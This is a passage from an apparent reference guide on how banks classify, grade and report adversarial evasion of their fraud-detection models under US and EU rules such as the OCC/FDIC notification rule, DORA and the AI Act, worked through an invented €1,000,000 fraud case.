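The tests should cover supplier upgrades as well as the bank's own repairs. When Tan and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the newer Sonnet 5 in the part of their system that rates payments, recall fell by 22 percentage points. Once a release passes, the bank should sign it and store new reference scores for later integrity checks.

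## Whether evasion of a fraud model counts as a security incident

A bank can record a successful evasion attack as a fraud loss, a failure of the fraud model or a security incident. The choice affects who investigates, what evidence is kept and whom the bank tells. Because evasion involves a deliberate adversary, the bank has good reason to treat it internally as a security incident. Any legal duty to report the attack is a separate matter. Under the main US and EU rules, it probably depends more on how the attacker got into the accounts and whether the bank's services suffered than on how the attacker fooled the model.

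### Three ways to record the same event

| | Fraud loss | Model failure | Security incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | Fraud team | Model's owner, with independent reviewers | Incident commander, usually from the security team |
| Evidence the bank is most likely to keep | Payment records, customers' statements, recipients' details | Model version, features, scores, training data | Access logs, device records, forensic copies of the model and settings |
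| Who hears about it | Customers, receiving banks, police | Model-risk committee, the model's supplier | Lawyers, senior managers, possibly the supervisor |
| When the case closes | After refunds and recoveries | After a repaired model passes its tests | After the bank has found and closed the attacker's route |

The harm customers feel is the stolen money, which fraud teams already know how to trace and refund. The label "fraud loss" also stays accurate whatever investigators find later, because the money was stolen even if nobody meant to evade the model. But fraud teams often open one case per customer. In the invented case, they could open 80 cases with an average loss of €12,500 and might never compare the transfers' scores.

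Recording the evasion as a model failure draws attention to the weakness that remains after the refunds. Even if the police arrested the hypothetical attacker, the model would still approve the same kind of transfer from somebody else. The model's owner is also best placed to repair it. But the owner may treat the attack as ordinary drift, retrain the model and never ask how the attacker knew which transfers the model would approve.

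Security investigators assume that someone is acting on purpose and will react to the bank's defences. They are therefore more likely to copy the evidence before anyone retrains the model, limit who knows about the response, and check whether an insider leaked the model. The drawback is the workload, because if the invented bank opened a security incident for every fraud its model missed, it would open 40 a day, or 14,600 a year, even if there were no evasion attacks.

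A workable compromise is to record every missed fraud as a loss, and to open a single security incident when several linked frauds show signs of deliberate evasion, such as scores bunched just below a threshold or a series of probes. The 400 crafted transfers would then form one incident, with the loss and the model repair recorded under the same case number. The bank should open the incident provisionally rather than wait for proof, because it may lose feature values and logs in the meantime. It can downgrade the incident later.

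A shared case also helps close the gap between fraud and cyber teams. Cunningham, Sundar and Bergeron argue in *Fraud Fighters United with MITRE F3* (2026) that this gap slows the response to an attack. CoSAI's framework includes a sample division of work for AI incidents. An incident commander is accountable for declaring the incident and taking the model offline, an AI engineer investigates, and the legal team is accountable for external communications. The sample has no role for a fraud team, so a bank would have to add one to deal with victims and receiving banks.

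### How published schemes classify evasion

CoSAI's framework classifies evasion in two ways. Its summary lists "adversarial evasion" under performance and robustness failures, alongside model drift, and lists data poisoning and model theft separately, under security vulnerabilities. But a later chapter on AI security incidents includes "model fooling", with the example of tape on a speed-limit sign that makes a car misread it. The same chapter lists tampering with a system's inputs as a violation of data integrity. A bank could therefore cite the framework to classify evasion of its fraud model as either a model failure or a security incident.

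MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists model evasion as an attack technique. This supports involving the security team, but ATLAS does not define when a company has suffered an incident. Use of the technique alone does not show that one occurred, because failed evasion attempts use the same technique as successful ones.

MITRE's newer Fight Fraud Framework, or F3, covers fraud that involves a digital method, such as phishing or malware. *MITRE Fight Fraud Framework™ (MITRE F3™)* (Bergeron, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) groups a fraudster's actions under seven goals: reconnaissance, resource development, initial access, defence evasion, positioning, execution and monetisation. Not every fraud includes all seven. In the invented case, logging in to a customer's account would be initial access, reading the payment history would be positioning, and sending the transfers would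 be execution. Moving the money out of the receiving accounts would be monetisation.

Choosing a transaction's amount or time to get a low fraud score fits best under defence evasion, which covers actions to avoid detection. It could also count as positioning, which includes manipulating transaction details. The design paper does not mention evasion of scoring models. Its examples of defence evasion are phone-number spoofing and social engineering. MITRE keeps the full list of techniques in a separate online matrix.

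Two of F3's principles make it hard to add evasion of a fraud model to the framework. Bergeron and colleagues want techniques that fraudsters have used in real incidents, and they require the institution to see a technique's effects. No confirmed case against a bank appears to be public, and a bank may see nothing of an attacker's tests on a surrogate model. A bank that documented an attack well could supply the missing example, but F3 would still only help it describe the attack. According to Help Net Security's *MITRE releases a shared fraud-cyber framework built from real attack data*, the framework does not score transactions or decide which ones to block.

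Banks also have to classify their operational losses. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, divides these losses into seven event types. One of them, external fraud, has separate subcategories for "theft and fraud" and "systems security". The second covers damage from hacking and theft of information that causes a financial loss.

The hypothetical €1,000,000 loss fits "theft and fraud" better than "systems security", because nobody damaged or altered the bank's systems. Systems security would be a reasonable choice if the attacker had stolen the customers' passwords from the bank's own servers. Both categories fall under external fraud, so the choice doesn't affect that total. Basel's scheme lists model errors under product flaws, but booking the loss there would obscure a theft by grouping it with the bank's own mistakes.

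These schemes classify different things, so an attack's label in one does not determine its label in another. The same attack can be recorded as a theft in the loss records, an evasion technique in a threat report and a robustness failure in the model's file.

### The US rule on notifying regulators

In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) require banks to report serious computer incidents within 36 hours. Under their rule, *Computer-Security Incident Notification Requirements for Banking Organizations and Their Bank Service Providers* (2021), a bank must report an event if it is a "computer-security incident" and is serious enough to be a "notification incident".

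A computer-security incident must cause "actual harm" to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system or the data in it. The regulators first proposed to include potential harm and violations of security or acceptable-use policies. That version would have covered evasion more easily, since a thief who uses a customer's login breaks almost any such policy. The regulators removed both parts after commenters called them too broad. Because a near miss must cause actual harm to count, a series of declined probes would usually fall outside the definition.

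#### Integrity when nobody altered the system

Availability did not suffer in the invented case, because the bank's systems kept working. Integrity is harder to judge.

On a narrow reading, integrity means that nobody has improperly changed a system or its data. The invented bank's model, settings and logs are all as the bank approved them. Each payment record correctly shows the amount and recipient that the attacker entered, and the model calculated each score as designed. The bank therefore made bad decisions without any loss of integrity in this narrow sense.

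On a broad reading, information can lack integrity even if nobody alters it after it arrives. Each crafted transfer falsely appeared to come from the customer, and the bank recorded it as a genuine payment. This reading has some support in US federal information-security law, which includes authenticity in its definition of integrity. It has less support from NIST's classification of evasion as an integrity violation, because that label concerns the model's performance, while the banking rule requires harm to an information system or its information.

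The narrow reading fits the rule better, because the regulators chose to require actual harm, and a correctly stored record of a false instruction is an odd example of harm to a system or its data. The broad reading would also make every payment made with a stolen password a computer-security incident, whether or not anyone evaded the model. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the regulators acknowledge that many banks manage computer-security incidents every day without having to report them.

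The bank may not need to settle the argument about integrity, because the attacker may have harmed confidentiality. Someone who logs in to a customer's account can see the balance and payment history. This is a more natural example of actual harm, and it would have occurred even if the fraud model had blocked every transfer. If the attacker had instead persuaded the 80 customers to send the money themselves, there might be no such harm, and the bank would have to rely on the argument about integrity.

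#### Whether the bank would have to give notice

A computer-security incident becomes a notification incident if it has materially disrupted or degraded one of the following, or is reasonably likely to:

- the bank's ability to operate or to serve a material portion of its customers
- a business line whose failure would cause a material loss of revenue, profit or franchise value
- operations whose failure would threaten the financial stability of the United States

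The invented attack would probably fail all three tests if it happened to a US bank. The bank continued to process about 100,000 transfers a day, and the 80 customers affected would be 0.016% of the total if it had 500,000 customers. The regulators say a bank should judge whether a loss is material to the organisation as a whole, so a net loss of €700,000 could be material at a very small bank but not at most larger ones.

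The regulators' seven examples also suggest that evasion falls outside the rule. They include long outages, a failed system upgrade, ransomware, and hacking that disables banking operations for an extended period. None is a theft that leaves the bank running normally. The rule covers accidents as well as attacks, which shows that the regulators care much more about the effect on the bank than about whether someone caused it on purpose.

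The answer could change if the bank had to suspend online transfers for a day to stop the losses. The 36 hours would start when the bank determined that a notification incident had occurred, not at the first crafted transfer or complaint. A bank that is unsure can ask its regulator. The regulators generally do not expect to penalise a bank for a mistaken notification.

An outside company that runs the fraud model may have a separate duty to notify the bank. The rule requires a service provider to notify affected banks when a computer-security incident materially disrupts or degrades a covered service for at least four hours, or is reasonably likely to. In the invented case, recall falls from 60% to 43% for ten days, which arguably degrades the service. But the evasion would also have to count as a computer-security incident at the provider, which raises the same dispute about integrity. A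 bank can avoid relying on the rule by requiring the provider by contract to report suspected evasion.

US banks still report suspicious activity under the Bank Secrecy Act even when they record an evasion only as a fraud loss, and regulators expect them to contact law enforcement about computer incidents that may be criminal.

### The EU's definition of an incident

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) sets rules for how financial firms manage risks from information and communication technology (ICT). It defines an ICT-related incident as an unplanned event, or series of linked events, that both compromises the security of network and information systems and has an adverse impact on the firm's services or on the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data.

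DORA also has a category for payment-related incidents at banks and payment companies, "whether ICT-related or not". These incidents must have an adverse impact on payment data or services, but they don't have to compromise a system's security. At first sight, the invented attack seems to fit this category better, because the bank's payment service sent €1,000,000 to criminals. The EBA repealed the category's separate reporting guidelines when DORA took over, according to its *E-mail alert January 17, 2025* (2025).

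#### Arguments for and against

The 400 transfers are a series of linked events that the bank did not plan. DORA takes its definition of security from the EU's NIS2 directive, which defines it as a system's ability to resist, "at a given level of confidence", events that may compromise data or services. The fraud model is part of the system that the bank relies on to resist false payment orders, and the attacker made the model useless against one kind of transfer. DORA also names authenticity separately from integrity, so the bank need not stretch "integrity" to cover a payment order that did not come from the customer.

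The phrase about confidence also supports the opposite view. Nobody expected a fraud model with 60% recall to stop every fraud, so a missed fraud does not by itself show that the system was less secure than intended. The attack did exploit a vulnerability, which DORA defines as a weakness in a system or control that can be exploited, but an incident requires more than a vulnerability and a loss. DORA defines a cyber-attack as a malicious ICT-related incident, so calling the event a cyber-attack assumes that it was an incident.

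#### What supervisors have said about phishing

The closest official guidance concerns phishing. In November 2025, the German supervisor BaFin asked whether a bank has suffered an incident when a customer clicks on a phishing link in a private email or enters a password on a fake bank website. BaFin reported that national supervisors differed in how they treated such cases. It also warned that most would be reportable if they counted as incidents, because they would regularly meet the reporting thresholds.

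The EU's three financial supervisory authorities said in the EBA's *Classification of phishing-attacks as a reportable major ICT-related incident* (February 2026) that phishing in the customer's private sphere is neither an ICT-related incident nor a payment-related one if it does not affect the bank's services. There can be an ICT-related incident if an attacker breaks into the bank itself, for example by phishing its employees, or if a large phishing campaign affects the bank's services.

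The answer does not mention fraud models or evasion. If the hypothetical attacker got the 80 passwords by phishing customers, the case falls between the supervisors' examples. The attacker went beyond deceiving customers by deliberately defeating one of the bank's controls, but did not break into the bank.

The supervisors' answer probably weakens the argument that evasion is an incident. Criminals usually phish for bank passwords to steal money, so if a few fraudulent payments counted as an effect on the bank's services, the exclusion for private phishing would cover very little. The supervisors therefore seem to mean something more than theft from individual accounts, but they do not say how many accounts or how much money would be enough.

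#### How different facts would change the classification

The table shows how changes to the hypothetical case would affect its likely classification. The classifications are judgements based on the wording of the rules, and no supervisor or court appears to have ruled on such a case.

| Change to the case | US computer-security incident? | ICT-related incident under DORA? |
|---|---|---|
| Customers sent the transfers after a fraudster deceived them | Only on the broad reading of integrity | Unlikely |
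| The attacker logged in with passwords phished from customers | Probably, because the attacker saw private data | Doubtful, unless the bank's services suffered |
| An insider copied the model for the attacker | Probably, because the model was confidential | Probably |
| An intruder raised the decision threshold | Yes | Yes |

Evasion most clearly counts as a security incident when an insider or intruder was involved, so the integrity checks and access review affect the legal classification as well as the repair. A bank that has not finished them should avoid telling its supervisor that nobody broke into its systems.

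Even if the attack is an incident under DORA, the bank has to report it only if it is "major", which depends on separate severity thresholds. DORA also lets firms voluntarily notify supervisors of significant cyber threats, meaning those that could lead to a major incident. An evasion method that would work on thousands of accounts might qualify, even if the bank stopped it after 80. The supervisor could then warn other banks without anyone having to decide whether the original attack was an incident.

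### The AI Act's treatment of fraud detection

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. An annex to the Act (European Union, 2024) lists systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk but exempts those that detect financial fraud. A model that only scores payments would probably fall outside the list even without the exemption, because it does not assess whether someone can repay a loan.

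The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) support this view. They describe the annex's list of uses as exhaustive and say that whether a system is on it depends on the system's intended purpose. Adding a human reviewer does not take a system off the list, but it can help show that the system performs only a minor or preparatory task.

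The same draft warns against splitting a high-risk system into parts to escape the rules. If a bank combined a fraud score with other models to decide who gets a loan, the whole combination could be high-risk. The rules are stricter for insurance. William Fry's *High Risk AI in Financial Services* explains that the exception for fraud detection does not cover systems that assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. Such a system stays high-risk even if it also helps detect fraud, unless the fraud detection is a separate system with its own purpose.

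The exception matters because the Act's duty to report serious incidents applies to providers of high-risk systems. A serious incident can include serious harm to property, which might cover a theft of €1,000,000. But if the invented bank's model only scores payments, the bank would not have to report the attack under this part of the Act, however large the loss. The exception does not affect the bank's duties under DORA.

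### US guidance on model risk

For a bank that records the attack as a model failure, the main US reference is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and FDIC on 17 April. It replaced the 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the examiners' handbook on the subject.

The new guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences associated with models, which may result from decisions based on their output. The invented attack fits that definition well because the bank lost money by approving transfers with low scores. The guidance recommends comparing a model's output with real outcomes and monitoring whether the model still performs as expected. If not, the bank may need to adjust or rebuild it.

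Its list of changes to watch for covers products, clients, data and market conditions, but not attackers. A bank could follow that list and still treat evasion as a change in customers' behaviour. It would need to add attack tests and a way to pass suspicious results to the security team.

The guidance also puts limited pressure on banks to act because it sets no enforceable standards. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

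The guidance's definition of a model covers statistical methods and conventional machine learning but excludes fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. An attacker who exploited a gap in such a rule could cause the same loss as one who evaded a model, but this would not be a model failure under the guidance. The guidance also excludes generative AI, so it would not cover a language model that rates payments, like the one in SR-Fraud. The OCC said in April that the regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative systems, so they may eventually address this exclusion.

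## Assigning severity when money has already been lost

A bank that treats an evasion attack as an incident also has to assign it a severity level, which usually determines how many people work on it, how fast they respond and which managers are told. Choosing a level is harder once money has been lost, because the damage already done and the remaining danger can warrant different levels.

### Four quantities that a single grade can hide

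The severity of the invented attack has four parts:

- **Money already lost:** €1,000,000 gross by the end of day ten.
- **Money still exposed each day:** €100,000 during the attack, and little or nothing once the bank has contained it.
- **People harmed:** 80 customers.
- **Repeatability:** whether the same method would still work, which it would until the bank repairs the model.

Consider two other invented incidents. In one, a bank has lost €1,000,000 but has blocked the receiving accounts and repaired its model. In the other, it has lost €50,000 and is losing another €20,000 a day. If L is the loss so far, E the daily exposure and T the number of days until containment, then:

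expected final loss = L + E × T

If containment takes three days, the continuing attack will cost €110,000 in total, far less than the contained attack. It still needs the faster response, because each day of delay costs €20,000. For the contained attack, speed matters mainly for freezing any stolen money that has not yet been transferred elsewhere. Refunds, a thorough investigation and a report to senior managers can mostly be handled in normal working hours.

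The actual loss should set a minimum severity grade. If the grade depended only on the remaining danger, a €1,000,000 theft would become a minor incident as soon as it ended, and the bank might never examine why its fraud system had approved 400 fraudulent transfers. But a small loss should not cap the grade, because the first €5,000 reported may be part of a much larger theft.

The number of people harmed should be counted separately from the amount lost, because the same sum can do very different damage. A large company may absorb a loss of €1,000,000, while 80 households that each lose €12,500 may be unable to pay their rent until the bank refunds them.

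### The EU's thresholds

DORA requires EU banks to report only "major" incidents, and the test for these is in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024). A bank first checks whether the incident affected critical services, then applies thresholds for six other criteria. The table applies those thresholds to the invented case, assuming the attack counts as an incident.

| Criterion | Threshold | Invented case |
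|---|---|---|
| Clients, financial counterparts and transactions | Over 10% of the service's clients, or over 100,000; over 30% of financial counterparts; over 10% of the daily average number or value of transactions; or any especially important client or counterpart | Not met |
| Reputation | Media coverage, repeated complaints from different clients, a likely breach of regulatory requirements, or a likely loss of clients that materially affects the business | Probably met once several victims complain |
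| Duration and downtime | Over 24 hours, or over 2 hours of downtime in systems that support critical functions | Met: ten days |
| Geographical spread | An impact in at least two EU countries | Met only if the attack affected clients or firms abroad |
| Data losses | Harm to data that affects the firm's business objectives or regulatory compliance, or malicious access that may cause data losses | Depends on how the attacker got in |
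| Economic impact | Costs and losses that exceed €100,000 or are likely to | Met early on day two |

The attack is far below the thresholds for clients and transactions. The 80 victims are 0.016% of the bank's assumed 500,000 customers. The crafted transfers are 0.04% of the bank's traffic during the attack, but the regulation compares all affected transactions with an average day, which gives 0.4%. At the European average of €5,370 per transfer, the bank moves about €537 million a day, so the stolen €1,000,000 is about 0.2% of a day's value. The attacker would have needed more than 10,000 crafted transfers, or about €54 million, to meet the transaction threshold.

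The bank's own response could change that result, because the regulation counts clients who could not use the service or suffered some other adverse impact. The step-up check described earlier would apply to 42,000 honest transfers over two weeks. The regulation does not settle whether a brief check makes a transfer "affected", but if so, the total would exceed the threshold of 10,000. Suspending all transfers for a day would clearly exceed it.

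The duration runs from when the incident occurs until it is resolved. If a bank discovers an attack late, it has to count back to the first trace in its logs. An evasion attack that nobody notices for a day will therefore almost always meet the duration threshold.

### How the thresholds combine

An incident is major if it affected critical services and either of these conditions also holds:

- someone gained malicious, unauthorised access to the firm's systems that may result in data losses
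- the incident met at least two of the other thresholds

According to the European Banking Authority's (EBA) *Critical Services Affected*, an incident affects critical services if it meets any one of three criteria: it affects systems that support critical or important functions, it affects a financial service that requires authorisation or is supervised, or it involves successful malicious access. The industry association that asked the question had warned that this reading would make almost every incident at a regulated firm major. The EBA replied that an incident must also meet the additional conditions to be major.

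A large loss alone does not make an incident major. If a criminal stole €50 million from one corporate customer and the invented bank stopped the attack within an hour, the loss would be about 9% of the bank's daily value, so the incident could meet only the economic threshold. An intruder who broke into the bank's systems and could have taken data would cause a major incident even without stealing any money.

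The invented attack meets both the economic and the duration thresholds, so it would be a major incident if it affected the bank's payment service. Under the supervisors' answer on phishing, published by the EBA, whether customer phishing counts as an incident at all also depends partly on whether it affected the bank's services. If the attacker used passwords phished from customers, the effect on the payment service therefore largely decides both whether the attack is an incident and whether it is major. Without such an effect, the bank has nothing to report under DORA, even though it lost €1,000,000.

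#### Repeated attacks

Smaller incidents can together count as one major incident if at least two occur within six months, they have the same apparent root cause, and they meet the test for a major incident when combined. All but the smallest firms must check for such patterns every month.

Suppose an attacker steals €60,000 over two days in March and another €60,000 in May by exploiting the same weakness in the model. If customers make no repeated complaints, each attack meets only the duration threshold. Together they cost €120,000 and meet the economic threshold too. The rule that related attacks count together also makes it harder to avoid reporting by opening 80 separate cases of €12,500 each.

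Apart from this rule, the EU test gives little weight to whether a method could work again, and it does not measure daily exposure. The €50,000 attack in the earlier comparison could be costing €20,000 a day and still not count as "major", at least until the bank recognised that the total was likely to pass €100,000. The EU classification is therefore a poor guide to how quickly a bank should act.

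### Gross loss, net loss and refunds

Firms must calculate the economic impact "without accounting for financial recoveries". In the invented case, the bank therefore counts €1,000,000 in stolen money, even after it recovers €300,000. The net loss of €700,000 would also exceed the threshold, but for smaller thefts the rule can change whether the threshold is met. A bank that loses €120,000 and recovers €50,000 still meets the economic threshold.

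The total also includes costs such as extra staff, lawyers, forensic work and compensation to customers. It excludes insurance premiums, routine maintenance and improvements made after the incident. If the invented bank spent €60,000 on forensic work and €150,000 on a better fraud model, the incident's economic impact would be €1,060,000. The bank should not add the €1,000,000 in refunds to the €1,000,000 stolen, since they are the same loss.

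Stolen funds count only if the firm is liable for them, so refund rules can change the result. The table shows how much of the stolen €1,000,000 would probably count, depending on how the attacker obtained the transfers.

| How the attacker obtained the transfers | Current EU rules | Planned EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| Logged in as the customers and paid | €1,000,000 | €1,000,000 |
| Posed as the customers' own bank and persuaded them to pay | Usually only what the bank chooses or is ordered to refund | €1,000,000, if the customers meet the conditions |
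| Posed as an investment adviser and persuaded them to pay | Usually only what the bank chooses or is ordered to refund | Usually the same as now |

The first row assumes that the customers were not involved in the fraud. If the bank later reclaims money from a grossly negligent customer, as the Court of Justice of the European Union allows, the cautious approach is to treat that money as a recovery and leave the gross figure unchanged.

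The planned rules, which are unlikely to apply before autumn 2028, would treat any payment that a fraudster starts or changes as unauthorised, according to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*. They would also require refunds when a fraudster poses as the customer's own bank. According to the Portugal Brief, the customer would have to notify the bank promptly and report the fraud to the police. The bank would then have 15 business days to pay or explain its refusal, and could refuse only if it had objective reasons to suspect fraud or gross negligence by the customer.

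The same theft could thus add little to the bank's losses before a change in the law and meet the economic threshold after it. For internal grading, a bank should count all the stolen money, whoever bears the loss. Otherwise it would overlook much of the harm, since customers bore about three quarters of the Irish fraud losses reported by EconoTimes.

#### What firms reported in the first year

The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) counts 3,383 major incidents in DORA's first year. Most qualified as major because of their duration or downtime, or because of the number of clients, counterparts or transactions affected, and most were not expensive thefts. System failures featured in 51%, while only 10% were cybersecurity incidents.

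About half the reports gave costs under €1,000, including zero, and another 15% left the field blank. The reported costs are probably too low, because some firms may have left out staff time they should have counted. Only about 3% of reports listed any recoveries, and a few firms entered dates where the form asked for the amount recovered.

Almost 60% of the incidents affected fewer than 1,000 clients or none, so a major incident with 80 victims would not be unusual. It would be unusual for an incident to cause a gross loss of €1,000,000 with €300,000 recovered.

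### Reporting deadlines

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) requires three reports on a major incident:

| Report | Deadline | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Initial notification | Within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it | What happened, how the firm discovered it, and which criteria it met |
| Intermediate report | Within 72 hours of the initial notification | The attacker's methods, the effect on clients' finances, and temporary measures |
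| Final report | Within one month of the latest intermediate report | Root causes, total costs and losses, and recoveries |

If a bank decides only later that an incident is major, it has four hours from that decision to report it, even if the first 24 hours have passed. It must send an updated intermediate report when normal operations resume. Some firms can wait until noon on the next working day if a deadline falls on a weekend or bank holiday, but banks can do this only for the final report.

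The first deadline for EU banks is much shorter than the 36 hours that US banks have after determining that they must notify their regulator. EU banks will therefore often have to report before they know whether the attack was evasion. They can do so because the initial notification requires information about the incident's origin only if it is available.

### Other ways to judge severity

#### OWASP's matrix for AI incidents

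OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025), from a non-profit organisation for software security, offers a severity matrix for incidents involving generative AI. Responders score the incident from 1 to 4 on up to five dimensions, including its effects on the system's function and on data. The highest score becomes the overall grade:

severity = max(s₁, …, s₅)

For example, an incident that scores 4 for its effect on data and no more than 2 elsewhere is critical. Averaging the scores would hide this, since 4, 2, 1, 1 and 1 average only 1.8. Under the EU test, by contrast, one very high value is usually not enough if a second threshold isn't met.

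Taking the highest score suits a theft, since a bank should not grade a large loss as minor just because its systems kept running. But an incident that scores 4 on one measure gets the same grade as one that scores 4 on all of them, and the grade does not show whether the danger is past or present. A bank should therefore record the separate scores next to the grade.

OWASP's example response times for a critical incident are 15 minutes to begin containment, four hours to remove the cause and eight hours to restore service. A bank could block a known recipient within 15 minutes. Four hours might be enough to replace an altered model file, but not to correct the labels, retrain the model and test it against new attacks.

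#### Microsoft's case for judgement

Microsoft argues that for AI incidents "severity resists simple quantification". For example, it considers inaccurate medical information more serious than an inaccurate trivia answer, even if the model makes the same kind of error. It considers severity frameworks useful guides but no substitute for judgement about who was affected and how.

In payment fraud, the bank can measure the main harm in money and count the victims, but these figures miss some of the harm. Going without €12,500 for a month can do more harm than going without it for a day, and a victim who cannot pay for medicine needs help sooner than one with ample savings. Reviewers could raise the severity grade for such reasons, but they should record them so that similar cases are graded alike.

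#### Materiality to investors

A bank listed in the United States may also have to judge whether an incident is material, meaning that there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Under rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023, a listed company has to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material.

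No fixed amount of loss makes an incident material to investors. A net loss of €700,000 would rarely matter to investors in a large bank, but the discovery that the same method worked against most of its customers might. An incident can therefore be serious for customers and supervisors without being material to investors.

### A worked grading scale

The scale below is specific to this reference and has no official standing. The amounts suit a bank the size of the invented one, and a much smaller or larger bank would need to change them. The highest score determines the grade, as in OWASP's matrix.

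| Grade | Gross loss so far | Exposed each day | Customers harmed | Does the method still work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, low | Under €10,000 | Under €1,000 | Fewer than 5 | No, a tested repair stops it |
| 2, moderate | €10,000 to €99,999 | €1,000 to €9,999 | 5 to 49 | Only if temporary measures fail |
| 3, high | €100,000 to €4,999,999 | €10,000 to €99,999 | 50 to 4,999 | Yes, on some customers |
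| 4, critical | €5,000,000 or more | €100,000 or more | 5,000 or more | Yes, on most customers |

The bank should score its best estimate of each quantity, including losses that customers have probably not yet reported. The gross loss and the number of customers harmed set the minimum grade, because containment does not reduce them. The other two scores can fall as the bank responds.

The daily exposure also determines how urgent the response is. A score of 3 or 4 justifies calling staff in at night, while with a score of 1 the work can usually continue in normal hours. The table scores the invented case and the €50,000 attack from the earlier comparison, assuming that attack has harmed ten customers.

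| Situation | Loss | Daily exposure | Customers | Method | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented attack, still running on day ten | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Invented attack, contained by temporary measures | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Invented attack, after a tested repair | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Continuing attack, €50,000 lost so far | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

After the repair, the contained €1,000,000 loss and the continuing €50,000 one have the same grade, although the first calls for a full review and a report to senior managers and the second calls for people to stop the attack immediately.

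### Changing the grade as complaints arrive

The first severity grade will often be too low, because customers report fraud late. Under current EU law, they may have up to 13 months to report an unauthorised payment, provided they do so without undue delay once they know about it. The table shows one way the invented case could develop.

| Day | What the bank learns or does | Known victims | Known gross loss | Grade |
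|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Two customers report transfers to the same account | 2 | €5,000 | 2, provisional |
| 6 | Most of the first 20 disputed transfers scored just below a threshold | 20 | €50,000 | 3 |
| 7 | A search of shared recipients finds 160 transfers, 40 of them from the past day | 45 | €400,000 | 4 |
| 10 | Blocks and a temporary rule stop the attack | 60 | €750,000 | 3 |
| 20 | The last late complaints arrive | 80 | €1,000,000 | 3 |
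| 45 | The bank recovers €300,000 | 80 | €1,000,000 | 3 |

By the end of day six, the attacker has taken €600,000, but the bank knows about only €50,000. The bank can treat the EU's economic threshold as met before the known loss passes €100,000, because losses "likely to exceed" that amount also count.

If the bank decides on day seven that the attack is a major incident under DORA, it has four hours to send the initial notification, and the intermediate report is due on day ten. If it sends an updated intermediate report after the last complaints on day 20, the final report is due around day 50, in time to include the recoveries. The bank should also record when it first became aware of the incident, because a supervisor may ask whether the 24-hour limit began on day six or earlier.

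A bank can also lower a grade when it learns that the event was less serious than it seemed. The EU's notification form allows a firm to reclassify an incident from major to non-major. That would be appropriate if the disputed transfers turned out to be unrelated frauds, but not merely because the bank had recovered some of the money.

#### Grading high early or waiting

Microsoft favours early escalation, because an unnecessary alarm costs little and a late one can cost a great deal. A simple calculation shows when this holds. If p is the probability that an attack is real, E the net loss per day, d the number of days that early escalation would save, and C the cost of a false alarm, escalating early is worthwhile if:

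p × E × d > C

In the invented case, the bank loses €70,000 a day net of recoveries. If escalating on day four instead of day seven ended the attack three days sooner, it would save €210,000. If a false alarm costs €10,000 in staff time, the bank should escalate once it believes there is about a 5% chance that the attack is real.

The case for waiting is that weak signs are common and real attacks may be rare. Suppose that three times a day, two complaints name the same recipient for ordinary reasons, and that an evasion attack happens once in ten years. Only about one such alarm in 11,000 would be the start of an attack. Escalating all of them would cost €30,000 a day, and staff would soon stop taking them seriously. On day four, the bank should therefore give the case a provisional grade and have one investigator look for linked transfers. By day six, the cluster of scores just below the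 threshold is strong enough evidence to justify a full response.

A high grade should first bring in more investigators and limited measures, such as blocks on known recipients, so that staff can grade early with less risk. If reaching grade 4 automatically shut down the bank's fraud model or suspended all transfers, staff would have good reason to grade low until they were certain.
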